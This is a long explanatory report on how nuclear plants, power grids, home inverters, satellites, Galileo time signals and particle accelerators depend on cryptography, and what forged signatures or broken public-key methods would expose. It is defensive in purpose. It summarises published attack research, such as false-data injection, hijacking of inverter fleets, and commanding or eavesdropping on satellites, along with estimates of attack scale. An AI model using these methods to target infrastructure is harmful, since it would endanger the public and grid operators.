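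In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic mechanisms hold the control rods above the core. If the current stops, the rods fall in and end the chain reaction within a few seconds. Many plants have four separate sets of sensors for quantities such as pressure and neutron flux. When two of the four sets detect a reading beyond its limit, circuits cut the current by opening breakers. Operators can also open the breakers with a hardwired switch. Boiling-water reactors use stored pressure to drive the rods in from below.

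A hardwired version of this chain never checks a key, so an attacker has nothing to forge. Losing power to the rod mechanisms also shuts the reactor down.

A reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. A reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat at full power still produces about 200 MW just after shutdown and about 15 MW a day later. Many designs need electric pumps to carry that heat away. The pumps normally run on grid power, with diesel generators as a backup, so a large blackout would put several plants on backup power at once, even if no one had broken into the plants' computers.

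### Where cryptography comes back in

A diode alone doesn't satisfy the NRC, because attackers can bypass it with portable media, tampered equipment, wireless devices or someone inside the plant. A technician may connect a laptop directly to a controller to program it. Plants can classify such laptops as critical assets or control them as portable devices.

The guidance requires that updates for equipment behind a diode contain no known malware and have not been changed on the way. Manufacturers commonly use a digital signature to show that an update has not been changed. If an attacker could forge the signature, the only check left might be a scan for known malware, which could easily miss malware written for one plant. The separate hash check suggested for old controllers would help here too, and staff can run the update on spare equipment before installing it.

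| Claim about the plant | What supports it | If an attacker can forge signatures |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network can send commands to safety equipment | One-way hardware | Still true |
| The reactor shuts down when it passes a limit | Sensors, voting circuits and breakers | Still true of hardwired circuits; digital ones depend on having the right software |
| Staff install only genuine updates | Malware scan and integrity check | Doubtful without a separate hash and a trial run |
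| Only authorised people change settings | Locked rooms, staff vetting and logins | Certificate logins fail, but the attacker must still reach the equipment |
| Outsiders cannot learn how guards protect the plant | Isolated computers and encrypted calls | An eavesdropper may be able to decrypt recorded calls |

Newer plants replace more of the hardwired circuits with software. A safety report from GE Vernova, the designer of the BWRX-300 small reactor, describes the reactor's instruments and controls as an integrated digital system. Such a system can still be secure, but engineers have to show that no single bad update could disable both the main protection and its backup. A backup that uses different technology is much better evidence of this than a second copy of the same software.

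The NRC has an alternative cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.110, written with newer reactors in mind. Slides by Sandia National Laboratories explain the three tiers of analysis that go with it. Designers first try to make dangerous consequences impossible, for example with cooling that needs no pumps. For the accidents that remain, they design a network that gives attackers no path to the equipment, and they turn to active controls last. This order suits a plant that might face broken cryptography, because logins and signatures belong mostly to the last tier. Sandia's *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) applies the network tier to one type of advanced reactor and notes that the work can begin while engineers are still designing the plant's systems.

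Remote operation could undo some of this. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that a new licensing framework, which the NRC made final in March 2026, was written with smaller staffs and remote operation in mind. A diode that only lets data out can't carry an operator's commands in, so authentication would become part of the safety argument. Designers could limit the damage by restricting the remote link to requesting a shutdown or changing power within hardwired limits. A forged shutdown request would then stop the reactor from generating electricity but leave it safe. If dozens of identical reactors relied on the same key, though, the lost electricity could cause problems for the grid.

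### Inspections and proposed changes

NRC inspectors now examine each plant's cybersecurity every three years. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the interval used to be two years, and that planned hours for routine security inspections of all kinds would fall from 287 a year to between 149 and 170. A cyber inspection takes two inspectors and a specialist about 70 hours, including a week on site. They select three critical systems and check things like the devices between levels, portable media and purchases of new equipment.

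The time falls to about 45 hours if the plant stages a realistic attack on a virtual copy of its network. This is a sensible way to test old equipment, because CISA warns that routine penetration testing risks interrupting many older systems. But a copy includes only the connections its builders knew about, so somebody still has to look for others, such as a forgotten modem. The NRC's procedure has no step for recording which cryptographic methods a plant relies on. Adding one would take little time, and the NRC would then know which plants to call when a method fails.

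The public record of incidents is limited. The NRC says that no plant has made a notification under its special rule for reporting cyber events. Plants have used the general safety and security reporting rules instead, so the lack of notifications under the special rule does not show that no cyber events occurred.

The June 2026 proposal would abolish the special reporting rule and let applicants for new plants choose between the two cyber rules. The revised guide accompanying it would have about 19 percent fewer security controls. The NRC says this would put safety and security ahead of general computer hygiene. Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the wider proposal would weaken defences against terrorists to save reactor owners money. Comments closed on 27 July. The security rule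 was apparently still not final three months later, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order.

The proposal would also loosen the rules for handling sensitive details of plants' physical security. This less noticed change matters more here than the number of controls. Plants must currently keep these details on stand-alone computers and discuss them only over equipment the NRC has approved. The proposal would let people view them from networked computers and discuss them over commercial products that meet a federal encryption standard, FIPS 140, which a product can meet while using RSA or elliptic curves. This would save designers a lot of trouble, but it would replace some physical isolation with cryptography just as doubts about that cryptography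 have grown. Requiring post-quantum key exchange in those products would remove most of this concern.

### Control centres and substations

The NRC's cyber rule stops at a nuclear plant's first connection with the outside power system. Beyond that point, the owners of large power stations and transmission lines follow standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and FERC approves. Regional bodies audit compliance. The standards sort equipment by how much its loss would affect the grid, so a 1,500 MW gas plant must meet stricter requirements than a 200 MW one.

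One of them, CIP-012, covers the links between control centres. Utilities must prevent disclosure of, and tampering with, the data they exchange to monitor and assess the grid. Since July 2026 they must also plan for losing the link. They can choose how to protect the data. Physical protection can work between neighbouring buildings, but over long distances they generally use encryption. CIP-012 does not cover telephone calls or the commands a control centre sends to its substations.

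If an attacker altered this data, operators might think an overloaded line was safe. Control centres have a partial defence that uses no cryptography. The power flowing into any junction has to equal the power flowing out, so software can compare hundreds of readings and reject those that don't fit. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows the layout of the grid and controls enough of the readings can falsify them in a way that passes this check. A few measurements that arrive by a separate route make this much harder.

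IEC 61850 defines how protective relays, breakers and measuring devices exchange data inside modern substations. A relay that detects a short circuit can broadcast a message telling breakers to open. The companion security standard, IEC 62351, adds TLS to slower connections and authentication codes to these fast messages. It originally signed the fast messages with RSA, which took too long to compute for the strictest delay limits, so the 2020 edition uses shared symmetric keys. Devices use certificates when they collect those keys, so the keys still depend on public-key cryptography unless the owner installs the keys by hand at every substation.

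Many relays measure the current themselves and trip a breaker over a direct wire, so a forged network message can't stop them. A forged message could still open a breaker that should stay closed, and someone with an engineer's access could change a relay's settings. Substations also need accurate clocks, which are often set by satellite signals that IEC 62351 does not authenticate.

Smaller sites have had fewer obligations. Since April 2026 a revised standard, CIP-003-9, has required their owners to be able to detect vendors' remote connections and switch them off. An owner can switch off a connection by unplugging a cable, which works even if the attacker can forge a login.

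### Many small devices that trust one key

Household devices mostly fall outside NERC's standards because each is far too small to matter to the grid. Together they may matter more than a power station. Operators keep enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of their largest plant, and continental Europe holds about 3 GW, roughly two large reactors. A million home solar inverters of 5 kW each add up to 5 GW on a sunny day. (An inverter turns the direct current from panels or a battery into alternating current for the grid.)

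Inverters usually fail one at a time, but if a million of them receive commands and updates from one manufacturer's cloud, they can all change at once. *800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu* (Fairley, 2015) describes a harmless example. The manufacturer Enphase changed the settings of some 800,000 small inverters in Hawaii in a day, so that they would stay connected through larger disturbances. An attacker with the same ability could make them disconnect.

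DNV's 2025 report for the trade association SolarPower Europe, *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, found that more than a dozen manufacturers each had well over 3 GW of inverters installed in Europe. Each manufacturer could switch off less than its installed total at any given moment, because some inverters are offline, some belong to owners who have disabled remote access, and all solar inverters are idle at night.

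An attacker who can forge an update signature would still have to break into the manufacturer's cloud or divert its traffic to reach home inverters, because they typically connect to that cloud and don't accept incoming connections from elsewhere. Manufacturers can make a mass change harder by releasing updates in small batches over several weeks and using different signing keys for different models. Separate keys limit the damage from a stolen key but don't help against someone who can break the signature method, so the batches need a limit that the update server can't override.

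Smart meters raise the same concern because many contain a switch that can disconnect a home. Anderson and Fuloria warned in *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010) that whoever controlled enough of these switches could cut off a large part of a country. Britain's system sends suppliers' commands through a central company, which holds them back when there are unusually many. This check would catch a mass of forged disconnection commands if the attacker had to send them through the company. The safest choice is to install meters without the switch in homes that don't need it.

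### How much would disturb a grid

Alternating current in Europe runs at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, because spinning generators give up some of their energy and slow down. At first it falls at a rate of

ΔP × 50 / (2E) Hz per second,

where ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Automatic relays in continental Europe start disconnecting customers at 49 Hz to prevent a complete collapse.

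Forescout, a security company, estimated in *SUN:DOWN* (2025) that an attacker would need control of 4.5 GW of solar power, less than 2 percent of Europe's installed capacity, to lower the grid's frequency enough for relays to disconnect customers. The effect of losing that much power depends on demand at the time. Suppose demand is 300 GW and the grid's spinning machines store five seconds' worth of it, or 1,500 gigawatt-seconds. Losing 4.5 GW would lower the frequency by 0.075 Hz in the first second. If 3 GW of reserve arrives steadily over 30 seconds, and demand falls by 1 percent for each hertz, the frequency bottoms out at about 49.3 Hz and nobody loses power. If demand is 200 GW, with proportionally less stored energy and the same reserve, the frequency falls to 48.9 Hz and the relays act. Operators therefore have reason to hold more reserve on sunny days when demand is low.

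Other researchers have studied attacks that manipulate electricity demand. In *Grid Shock* (2017), Dabrowski, Ullrich and Weippl calculated that 2.5 to 9.8 million hijacked computers and other devices could disturb the European grid by changing their power consumption simultaneously. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated attacks using high-powered appliances. In their model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1 percent rise in demand overloaded one line after another until 86 percent of the load had lost power. They estimated that causing this rise would take about 210,000 air conditioners.

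In *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy* (2019), Huang, Cardenas and Baldick disputed how far such failures would spread. They modelled a North American grid with more than 5,000 junctions and included the protective relays in much more detail. In their simulations, similar attacks could split the grid or force it to disconnect some customers, but the protections prevented a system-wide blackout. This is the more convincing result for a well-run grid, since relays exist to stop this kind of cascade. It assumes that the relays work and have the right settings, but an attacker with forged engineering access might be able to change those settings.

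An accident tested Britain's grid on 9 August 2019, when lightning struck a transmission line. The grid lost about 1.9 GW of generation, including several hundred megawatts from small generators that disconnected themselves, and had only 1 GW in reserve. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, and electricity returned within an hour. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, also not an attack, spread through excessive voltage. These frequency calculations don't cover that danger, and inverters help to control voltage as well as supply power.

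Recovery could take longer if an attack left devices with bad firmware in many places. GAO's *Improvements Needed in Addressing Risks to Operational Technology* (2024), an audit for Congress, reported that CISA had four employees and five contractors to respond to OT incidents, and that CISA considered this too few for significant attacks in several places at once. Nobody could send a technician to a million homes within a week, so owners of inverters and batteries need a way to restore safe factory settings by hand and keep the devices running without the manufacturer's cloud. Lithuania has gone further for solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kW. Since May 2025, it has barred manufacturers from countries it considers hostile, including China, from controlling these sites remotely.

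## Measurements and developer surveys: satellites

A technician can't visit a satellite to reset it by hand, as one eventually could with a home inverter. Satellites also lack the barriers, such as locked doors and firewalls, that protect most plants on the ground. A satellite has to receive radio signals from the ground below, and anyone there with a suitable transmitter can send it some. Operators once relied on the high cost of ground stations for protection, but a working one now costs less than $10,000, and companies such as Amazon rent out time on theirs. Cryptography is therefore the main way for a satellite to distinguish its operator's commands from anyone else's, but many satellites don't use it.

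### Commands, data and the ground station

A satellite consists of a bus and a payload. The bus keeps the satellite working and includes the main computer, the batteries and the equipment that points it in the right direction. The payload does the satellite's job, such as taking pictures or relaying telephone calls. Operators control the bus over a command link, and the payload sends its pictures or calls over a data link, which often uses a different radio and different protection.

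An attacker who can forge messages on the command link may gain control of the satellite, while one who can read the data link learns only what passes over it. The ground station is a third way in. Operators usually reach its antenna through ordinary computer networks, with the same kinds of VPNs and logins that a water utility uses. An intruder there, like those who attacked Viasat's network in 2022, doesn't have to break the encryption on the radio link, because the station's own equipment will encrypt and authenticate the intruder's commands.

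The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a group of space agencies, publishes most of the standards for these links. It issued its Space Data Link Security protocol in 2015, and the international standards body ISO (2016) adopted it the next year. According to CCSDS (2021), the protocol adds a header and trailer to each block of commands or data. The header identifies the key and can number the message so that the satellite can reject repeats, and the trailer holds an authentication code. Operators can choose authentication, encryption or both. The protocol does not protect against jamming, an intruder in the control room, or a fault in the software that carries out the commands.

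A companion standard, ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems*, recommends a single symmetric cipher, AES, and leaves each mission to decide how to distribute its keys. If engineers load the keys before launch, an attacker who can factor large numbers gains nothing on the command link.

But the protocol is optional. *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), a draft proposal for a new command protocol, reports that established government missions use the existing protocol, while many older, commercial and small satellites send commands with no protection. According to *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform*, some commercial operators have relied on nobody else knowing their message format.

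### What researchers found in satellite software

In 2023 Willbold and colleagues reported 13 vulnerabilities in the onboard software of three research satellites. They had obtained the software after long negotiations with the developers.

The smallest satellite, Estonia's ESTCube-1, had neither encryption nor authentication on its commands, so anyone with a ground station could have controlled it while it was in service. The researchers rebuilt its main computer with the same kind of chip, ran the original software and took it over by sending commands. They demonstrated their control by playing a sound through a speaker connected in place of part of the payload.

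OPS-SAT, which the European Space Agency launched in 2019, had two radios that accepted commands. One was protected. The software for the other included encryption and authentication, but the developers had switched both off. The third satellite, the University of Stuttgart's Flying Laptop, encrypted its commands but did not authenticate them. That might let an attacker replay an old command or alter an encrypted one, though the researchers considered the risk fairly limited.

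Two of the satellites also accepted commands that could overwrite any part of the computer's memory. Such commands help find faults, but they leave authentication as the only protection against a complete takeover. Other weaknesses were in shared software, including a flaw in a file-storage library that flew on roughly 75 spacecraft, although OPS-SAT itself did not expose the faulty function to radio commands. More recent work, including *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) and *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026), examines flight software more generally.

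To find out whether the three satellites were typical, Willbold and colleagues surveyed 19 satellite developers in Europe, who gave details of 17 satellites. Nine had some measure to stop outsiders from controlling them and three had none. For the other five, the developers did not know or would not say. Developers named encryption and a secret protocol five times each as measures they used. Only two reported penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in.

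The researchers concluded that most small satellites in low orbit, apart from those in large constellations, have no protection on their commands. A sample of 17 satellites is too small to support that conclusion, especially with five answers missing. The survey is also a poor guide to military satellites or large communications networks. It does show that some professional teams still regard keeping the message format secret as a form of access control. An AI that is good at analysing unfamiliar software would make that secrecy even less reliable.

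### What a rooftop dish picked up

Many remote sites get their network connection from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. Most simply repeat the signals they receive over an area that may be thousands of kilometres across. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Look Up*, recorded these signals with about $650 of consumer equipment on a roof in San Diego. They scanned 39 satellites and recorded at least three minutes from each of 411 transponders, the relays that carry separate channels.

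Half the links contained unencrypted internet-protocol traffic. Only 6 percent of the transponders from which the researchers recovered such traffic consistently used IPsec, a standard method of encrypting traffic between networks. Satellite television was better protected because broadcasters lose money when people watch without paying.

One transponder carried internal traffic from the Comisión Federal de Electricidad, a Mexican electricity company with 46 million customers. The traffic included repair orders with customers' names and addresses, reports of equipment failures and safety hazards, and web forms that listed substations. The researchers also found unencrypted traffic from other utilities and from offshore oil and gas platforms, but withheld the details while they warned the owners.

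The researchers only listened, and only to traffic going out to remote sites, so they did not show that anyone could send commands to a substation. They did see passwords that staff at Walmart's Mexican stores used to log in to an inventory system. Anyone under the satellite could read these passwords, and a utility's engineers could expose theirs in the same way.

Customers left encryption off for several reasons. Some equipment makers charge extra for it, it uses power that a solar-powered site may not have, and Panasonic told the researchers that it could reduce a link's capacity by 20 to 30 percent. Some emergency services turned it off to make their calls more reliable. Other customers thought their traffic was encrypted. One of them, a telecommunications company in Alaska, discovered that its VPN ended at the satellite modem, so its traffic crossed the satellite link unprotected. Plant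 owners who use satellite links should check where their VPN ends, because the connection works normally even if the VPN ends in the wrong place.

This kind of link is fairly easy to repair. A satellite that only repeats signals works the same way however its customers encrypt them, so they can replace the encryption method in their equipment on the ground. The researchers had intercepted T-Mobile customers' calls and text messages, and the company soon turned encryption on.

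### Which satellites depend on unbroken cryptography

| Protection for commands | Example | What breaking cryptography would add |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a secret message format | ESTCube-1 | Nothing, because an outsider who knows the format can already send commands |
| Encryption without authentication | Flying Laptop | The ability to write any command, instead of replaying or altering old ones |
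| Authentication with keys loaded before launch | Missions that follow the CCSDS standards this way | Control of the satellite, but only for an attacker who can break AES |
| Authentication with keys that arrive through a public-key exchange | Networks that distribute keys automatically | Control of the satellite for an attacker who can break RSA or elliptic curves |
| Any of these, with public-key logins at the ground station | Possible for any operator | Access to equipment that will authenticate the attacker's commands |

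A break in public-key cryptography would therefore matter most for ground stations and for modern, well-run satellites that get their keys through a public-key exchange. *What is Cybersecurity in Space?* (2025) claims more broadly that RSA and elliptic curves protect most space data today. That is hard to reconcile with the amount of unencrypted traffic Zhang and colleagues found, or with the symmetric cipher in the CCSDS standards.

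An attacker who controls a satellite could interrupt its service or drain its batteries until it cannot restart. If the satellite has thrusters, the attacker might also try to steer it into another satellite, and debris from the collision could endanger many more.

### Time signals for grids and telephone networks

Navigation satellites broadcast their positions and the time. A receiver compares signals from at least four of them to calculate its own position and correct its clock. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) lists energy, utilities and telecommunications among the industries that use these signals.

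Grid operators use time signals from satellites to compare the phase of alternating current at distant substations. At 50 Hz one cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so a clock error of 1 millisecond shifts a measurement by 18 degrees, enough to make a healthy line look overloaded. Mobile networks in which neighbouring masts take turns on the same frequency need clocks that agree to within about 3 microseconds.

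The civil GPS signals in general use carry no authentication, so an attacker can imitate them (known as spoofing) without breaking any cryptography. The European Commission (2025) reports that aircraft and other users already experience daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres in places such as the Baltic and the Black Sea. A US advisory board has recommended an authentication service for GPS receivers with internet access, according to RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025).

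Europe's Galileo system has offered authentication to all users since July 2025, through its OSNMA service. The satellites reveal each key after they have used it. If every receiver held the same secret key instead, someone could extract it from one receiver and use it to deceive the others.

Galileo's operators prepare the keys in advance. They hash a secret number, then hash each result in turn to make a long chain. The last value is the root key, which they publish, and they use the others in reverse order. Every 30 seconds the satellites broadcast authentication codes for their navigation data, and normally 30 seconds later they broadcast the key that produced those codes. The receiver hashes this key repeatedly until it reaches the root key, which proves that the key belongs to the chain, and then uses the key to check the codes. A forger learns the key too late to use it, as long as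 the receiver's clock is roughly right.

Galileo also uses an elliptic-curve signature so that receivers can check that the root key is genuine. *Assessment of cryptographic approaches for a quantum-resistant Galileo OSNMA* (Junquera-Sánchez, Hernando-Ramiro and colleagues, 2023) identifies this signature as the part that a quantum computer would break. Anyone able to forge the signature, with a quantum computer or by other means, could make a new chain, sign its root key in Galileo's name and broadcast false data that passes every check. The hash functions would still be secure, but they would authenticate the attacker's chain. Receivers can reduce the danger by storing the root key they have already verified and raising an alarm if it changes unexpectedly.

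### Why Galileo cannot simply use a new signature

OSNMA had to fit into 40 spare bits that each satellite sends every two seconds. After other data, this leaves 104 bits (13 bytes) every 30 seconds for the root key and its signature. The format allows at most 16 of these 13-byte pieces, or 208 bytes in total.

An elliptic-curve signature can fit in 64 bytes. Falcon, one of the most compact post-quantum signatures NIST has selected, takes about 666 bytes, and the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420. Even if OSNMA's format allowed signatures this large, a single satellite would need 26 minutes to send the Falcon signature and more than an hour and a half to send the ML-DSA one. Junquera-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that OSNMA would need significant changes to withstand a quantum attacker.

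Hash functions may offer a smaller solution. Suppose Galileo's operators prepared 16 chains in advance and hashed their root keys together in pairs, then hashed the results in pairs until only one value remained. A receiver that already held this final value could verify any of the 16 root keys from four hashes, which take 128 bytes. Galileo already uses this kind of tree to check new public keys. But the operators would have to keep the secrets for future chains safe for years and could not add unplanned chains. *E-GIANTS Project Concludes Study on GNSS Authentication and Security Improvements*, from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, reports that the project has explored similar designs but that they need more study before large-scale use.

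Even with better signatures, OSNMA would authenticate only a message's contents, not its arrival time. An attacker can record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it after a short delay, which changes the time or position the receiver calculates while every code remains valid. Galileo is preparing another service to authenticate the ranging signal itself. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes tests that began in December 2025.

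Equipment makers have begun to adopt OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) mentions both a timing receiver for critical infrastructure and plans to authenticate GPS navigation data. But the European Union restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless other approved equipment supplements it. Grid and telephone companies should therefore keep a second source of time. A rubidium clock on site typically stays accurate to within a few microseconds for about a day, and an optical fibre can bring the time from a clock elsewhere. If the satellite time suddenly differs from both, the equipment can ignore it and alert an engineer.

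### What operators can prepare before launch

Symmetric keys take up little storage. A different 256-bit AES key for every day of a 15-year mission would need about 175 kilobytes, and even one-time authentication would be feasible for a satellite that receives few commands. Operators should give each satellite its own keys, so that one leak does not expose a whole fleet, and keep some keys offline for emergencies. They also need backups, because losing the last valid key could mean losing the satellite. An unprotected recovery command would let the operator regain control, but any attacker who discovered it could use it too.

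Limits on commands help if someone gets past authentication. Engineers can leave debugging commands out of the flight software, cap the length of a thruster burn and use a separate circuit to stop the batteries from draining completely. They can also make the satellite wait before it obeys a dangerous command. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, so a delay of several orbits would give operators a chance to notice the command and cancel it. An urgent manoeuvre to avoid a collision could not wait that long, so engineers would need to treat short burns differently.

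Most satellites have a safe mode for serious faults, in which they turn their solar panels towards the Sun, switch off equipment they don't need and wait for instructions. This keeps them running, but if an attacker can forge commands, those instructions may come from the attacker. Safe mode is more useful if the satellite restarts from a permanent copy of its original software and accepts only commands authenticated with the emergency keys. The permanent copy must not rely on an old RSA signature, because nobody can replace the copy later.

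### Changing the cryptography in orbit

Operators can often update a satellite's software, but not a decryption circuit built into its hardware. The ESTCube-1 team told Willbold and colleagues that uploading new firmware took several days to a week over a 9,600-bit-per-second radio link. The update also has to travel over the link whose cryptography it repairs. An operator who waits until attackers can forge commands may therefore have to compete with them for control of the satellite.

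*What is Cybersecurity in Space?* points out that satellites launched in 2024 must still be secure in 2040. New satellites can use post-quantum methods from the start, but these methods need longer messages. At 9,600 bits a second, an ML-DSA signature takes about two seconds to send, compared with a twentieth of a second for an elliptic-curve one. That delay hardly matters for a firmware update but could be a serious burden if every command needed a signature.

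Proving identity with certificates takes even more data. In *Practical Post-Quantum Cryptography for Bandwidth Constrained or Non-Terrestrial Networks*, Eichen, Llosa and colleagues (2026) warn that completing the exchange often enough for routine key changes may be difficult on some satellite links. If each packet has a 98 percent chance of arriving, a two-packet exchange succeeds at the first attempt 96 percent of the time, but a 15-packet exchange only 74 percent. The sender can resend lost packets, although this takes time and the satellite may pass out of view. Eichen and colleagues also find that certificates could restrict low-power devices to the lowest of NIST's post-quantum security levels.

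The European Space Agency has helped fund a lighter method of agreeing on keys. *Efficient and Quantum-safe Internet Key Exchange Protocols for Satellite Communications* (2026) adapts the protocol that many VPNs use, and argues that growing satellite networks need to distribute keys automatically. If every pair of satellites in a network of 1,000 shared a separate key, each satellite would need only about 32 kilobytes to store its keys, but adding a satellite would mean putting a new key on all the others. *Toward Space-Based Public Key Systems* (2026) proposes trust services in orbit to support public-key cryptography. These services would make large networks easier to run, but more of those networks would then depend on public-key methods.

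Combining methods reduces that risk. *Combined Quantum and Post-Quantum Security for Earth-Satellite Channels* (2025) uses several kinds of cryptography together, including keys sent as pulses of light, and recommends designs in which engineers can replace any one of them. Sending keys by light requires precise aim and suitable weather. The command link could use a simpler combination, already available for VPN tunnels, by mixing an AES key loaded before launch into every post-quantum key exchange. If someone broke the exchange, the AES key would still protect the link while the operator sent a replacement method.

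## Engineering records: particle accelerators

Unlike a satellite, a particle accelerator is accessible to technicians whenever the beam is off. Its most important protections are mostly circuits that do not check cryptographic keys. Someone who broke cryptography might destroy some very expensive equipment at a research laboratory and set its work back by months, but would have difficulty harming anyone outside the laboratory. Medical accelerators are more dangerous because they aim a beam at a patient.

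### What the control system does

An accelerator uses electric fields to speed up charged particles, such as protons or electrons, and usually magnets to steer and focus them. The control system sets the current in each magnet, times the electric fields, and monitors the vacuum, the cooling and the position of the beam. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the control system uses more than 2,200 specialised computers and 17,000 embedded devices, according to InfoQ (2026). CERN designs them to last 10 to 15 years, to match the accelerators' long shutdowns. It recently chose a different version of Linux because newer releases of a leading alternative would not run on thousands of working control computers.

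Laboratories have kept these systems open because many people need to use them. Physicists adjust the machine constantly, visiting scientists bring their own instruments, and engineers often change the software. Arnold's *Channel Access Security Requirements* describes an early design at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago that let staff change settings from the control rooms or even their offices. Nearby Fermilab customarily lets staff run control programs from computers anywhere on site, according to *Controls at the Fermilab PIP-II Superconducting Linac* (2024). This openness is reasonable where a wrong setting usually means losing an hour of beam, but it leaves little to stop an infected office computer from changing a magnet's settings.

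### EPICS and its secure version

Many laboratories build their control systems with EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System. Argonne and Los Alamos developed this software toolkit in the early 1990s. The *Conceptual Design Report of Super Tau-Charm Facility* (2025) chose it for a planned Chinese collider after comparing it with several alternatives. EPICS gives every reading and setting a name, called a process variable. To change a magnet's current, a program sends a new value to that setting's name, and the computer connected to the magnet applies it.

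The older EPICS protocol, Channel Access, has no cryptography. According to EPICS's *IOC Access Security*, its access rules depend on the user's name and the computer they are logged in to. The user's own software supplies the name and nothing verifies it, so the rules are better at preventing colleagues' mistakes than at stopping an intruder. In *TLS/SSL protocols for EPICS*, the EPICS developer Andrew Johnson (2025) wrote that Channel Access will probably never support encryption or signatures.

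A newer protocol, PVAccess, is getting both. *Cyber Secure Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System* (McIntyre, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes Secure PVAccess, which sends messages over TLS and identifies people and programs by certificates. A device can then check who is asking before it lets them change a particular variable. Four laboratories in the United States and Britain were testing Secure PVAccess in April 2025, according to *EPICS Cybersecurity Update* (McIntyre, 2025), but in November Johnson said that no released version of EPICS included it yet.

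SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California, already uses it on one sensitive link. The link, described in Zhou's *Secure integration of SLAC S3DF with EPICS control systems*, connects powerful computers on an outside scientific network to gateways that serve working accelerators. The computers use machine learning to tune the beam. They prove their identity to Kerberos, a login service based mainly on shared keys, and then receive short-lived certificates.

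An adversary who could forge certificates would not need to defeat Kerberos. Short expiry times limit the use of a stolen key, but they would not stop someone who could make new certificates. Secure PVAccess would then offer little more protection inside a laboratory than Channel Access does now. Losing that protection would matter more on SLAC's link, where certificates help guard the boundary with another network.

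Gateways can limit the damage. *Infrastructure and Cyber Security* (Derbenev, Shafer and Wilkins, 2025) describes gateways at Brookhaven National Laboratory that let people read variables but not change them, unless they belong to a group with permission for that part of the machine. For outside connections, a laboratory could permanently block changes to dangerous settings and allow other settings to change only within a narrow range. An attacker with a forged identity would not get past those limits, as long as nobody could change them from outside.

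Secure PVAccess remains compatible with the unsecured protocol, so laboratories can convert their equipment gradually. But while both protocols run on the same network, an impostor can still answer requests for a variable over the unsecured one.

### CERN's controller tests and what has changed

In the mid-2000s CERN built a test stand to find out how well its industrial controllers would withstand ordinary network attacks. The team ran 53 tests on 31 devices from seven manufacturers, testing some devices with several firmware versions (Lüders 2009, *Control Systems Under Attack !?*). Under a flood of malformed traffic, a quarter of the controllers stopped responding until someone switched them off and on again. In a vulnerability scan of the kind office IT departments run, 17 percent crashed and another 15 percent had significant weaknesses, such as files anyone could reach without a password.

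The devices were idle during these tests. Lüders (2008) reports in *(No) Security in Automation!?* that controllers running as they would in service were much more likely to lose contact, although newer firmware often did better. The percentages are old and are weak evidence about controllers on sale today. CERN showed the results to manufacturers, who replied that there was no market demand for security in controllers.

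Any office computer at CERN could connect directly to the accelerators' controllers until January 2006, when CERN began filtering traffic between office computers and the Technical Network, which runs the accelerators. CERN's *Monday 9 January 2006*, a notice to staff, lists the few services that stayed open between them. The filter was coarse, because any office computer that CERN had marked as trusted could still reach everything on the Technical Network. According to CERN's *Computer Security*, a column for staff, an audit in 2023 required finer filtering. CERN planned to install new firewalls before its next long shutdown and to use the shutdown to write detailed rules for which machines may use which services.

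The network has improved more than the devices on it. In a later column, CERN describes recent tests that required no cryptanalysis. Malformed messages alone broke custom circuit boards used for fast feedback control, and some boards needed their firmware reloaded. Testers also bypassed the login of a supervisory system and found, on public websites, passwords that CERN could not systematically change.

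Breaking cryptography would mainly help an attacker who does not yet have access. At the *9th Control System Cyber-Security Workshop (CS)2/HEP* (2025), Lüders described remote access as essential to running accelerators but also as a way for attackers to reach poorly protected systems. The new firewall rules would still restrict which systems someone with a forged login could reach next.

### Protecting the collider from its own beam

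CERN's largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel. By design, each beam has 2,808 bunches of about 1.15 × 10¹¹ protons, and each proton carries 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts), or about 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ joules. Multiplying these three numbers gives 362 megajoules (MJ) per beam, the figure reported in *LHC Machine Protection* by Schmidt, Assmann and colleagues. Zerlauth compares this to the energy of a 200-metre train travelling at 155 km/h. That energy would melt roughly half a tonne of copper, and simulations described by CERN Courier suggest that the beam could bore through a copper block 20 metres long.

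A proton circles the LHC in about 90 microseconds, too fast for an operator to react, so sensors around the ring detect stray particles and failing equipment. Each protected system sends a continuous "permit" signal to the beam interlock over dedicated wiring. If any permit stops, fast magnets kick the beam out of the ring and down a 700-metre line into large graphite blocks, the only parts of the LHC that can withstand a full beam. Losing a signal therefore shuts the beam down safely, just as a reactor's control rods shut it down when they lose power.

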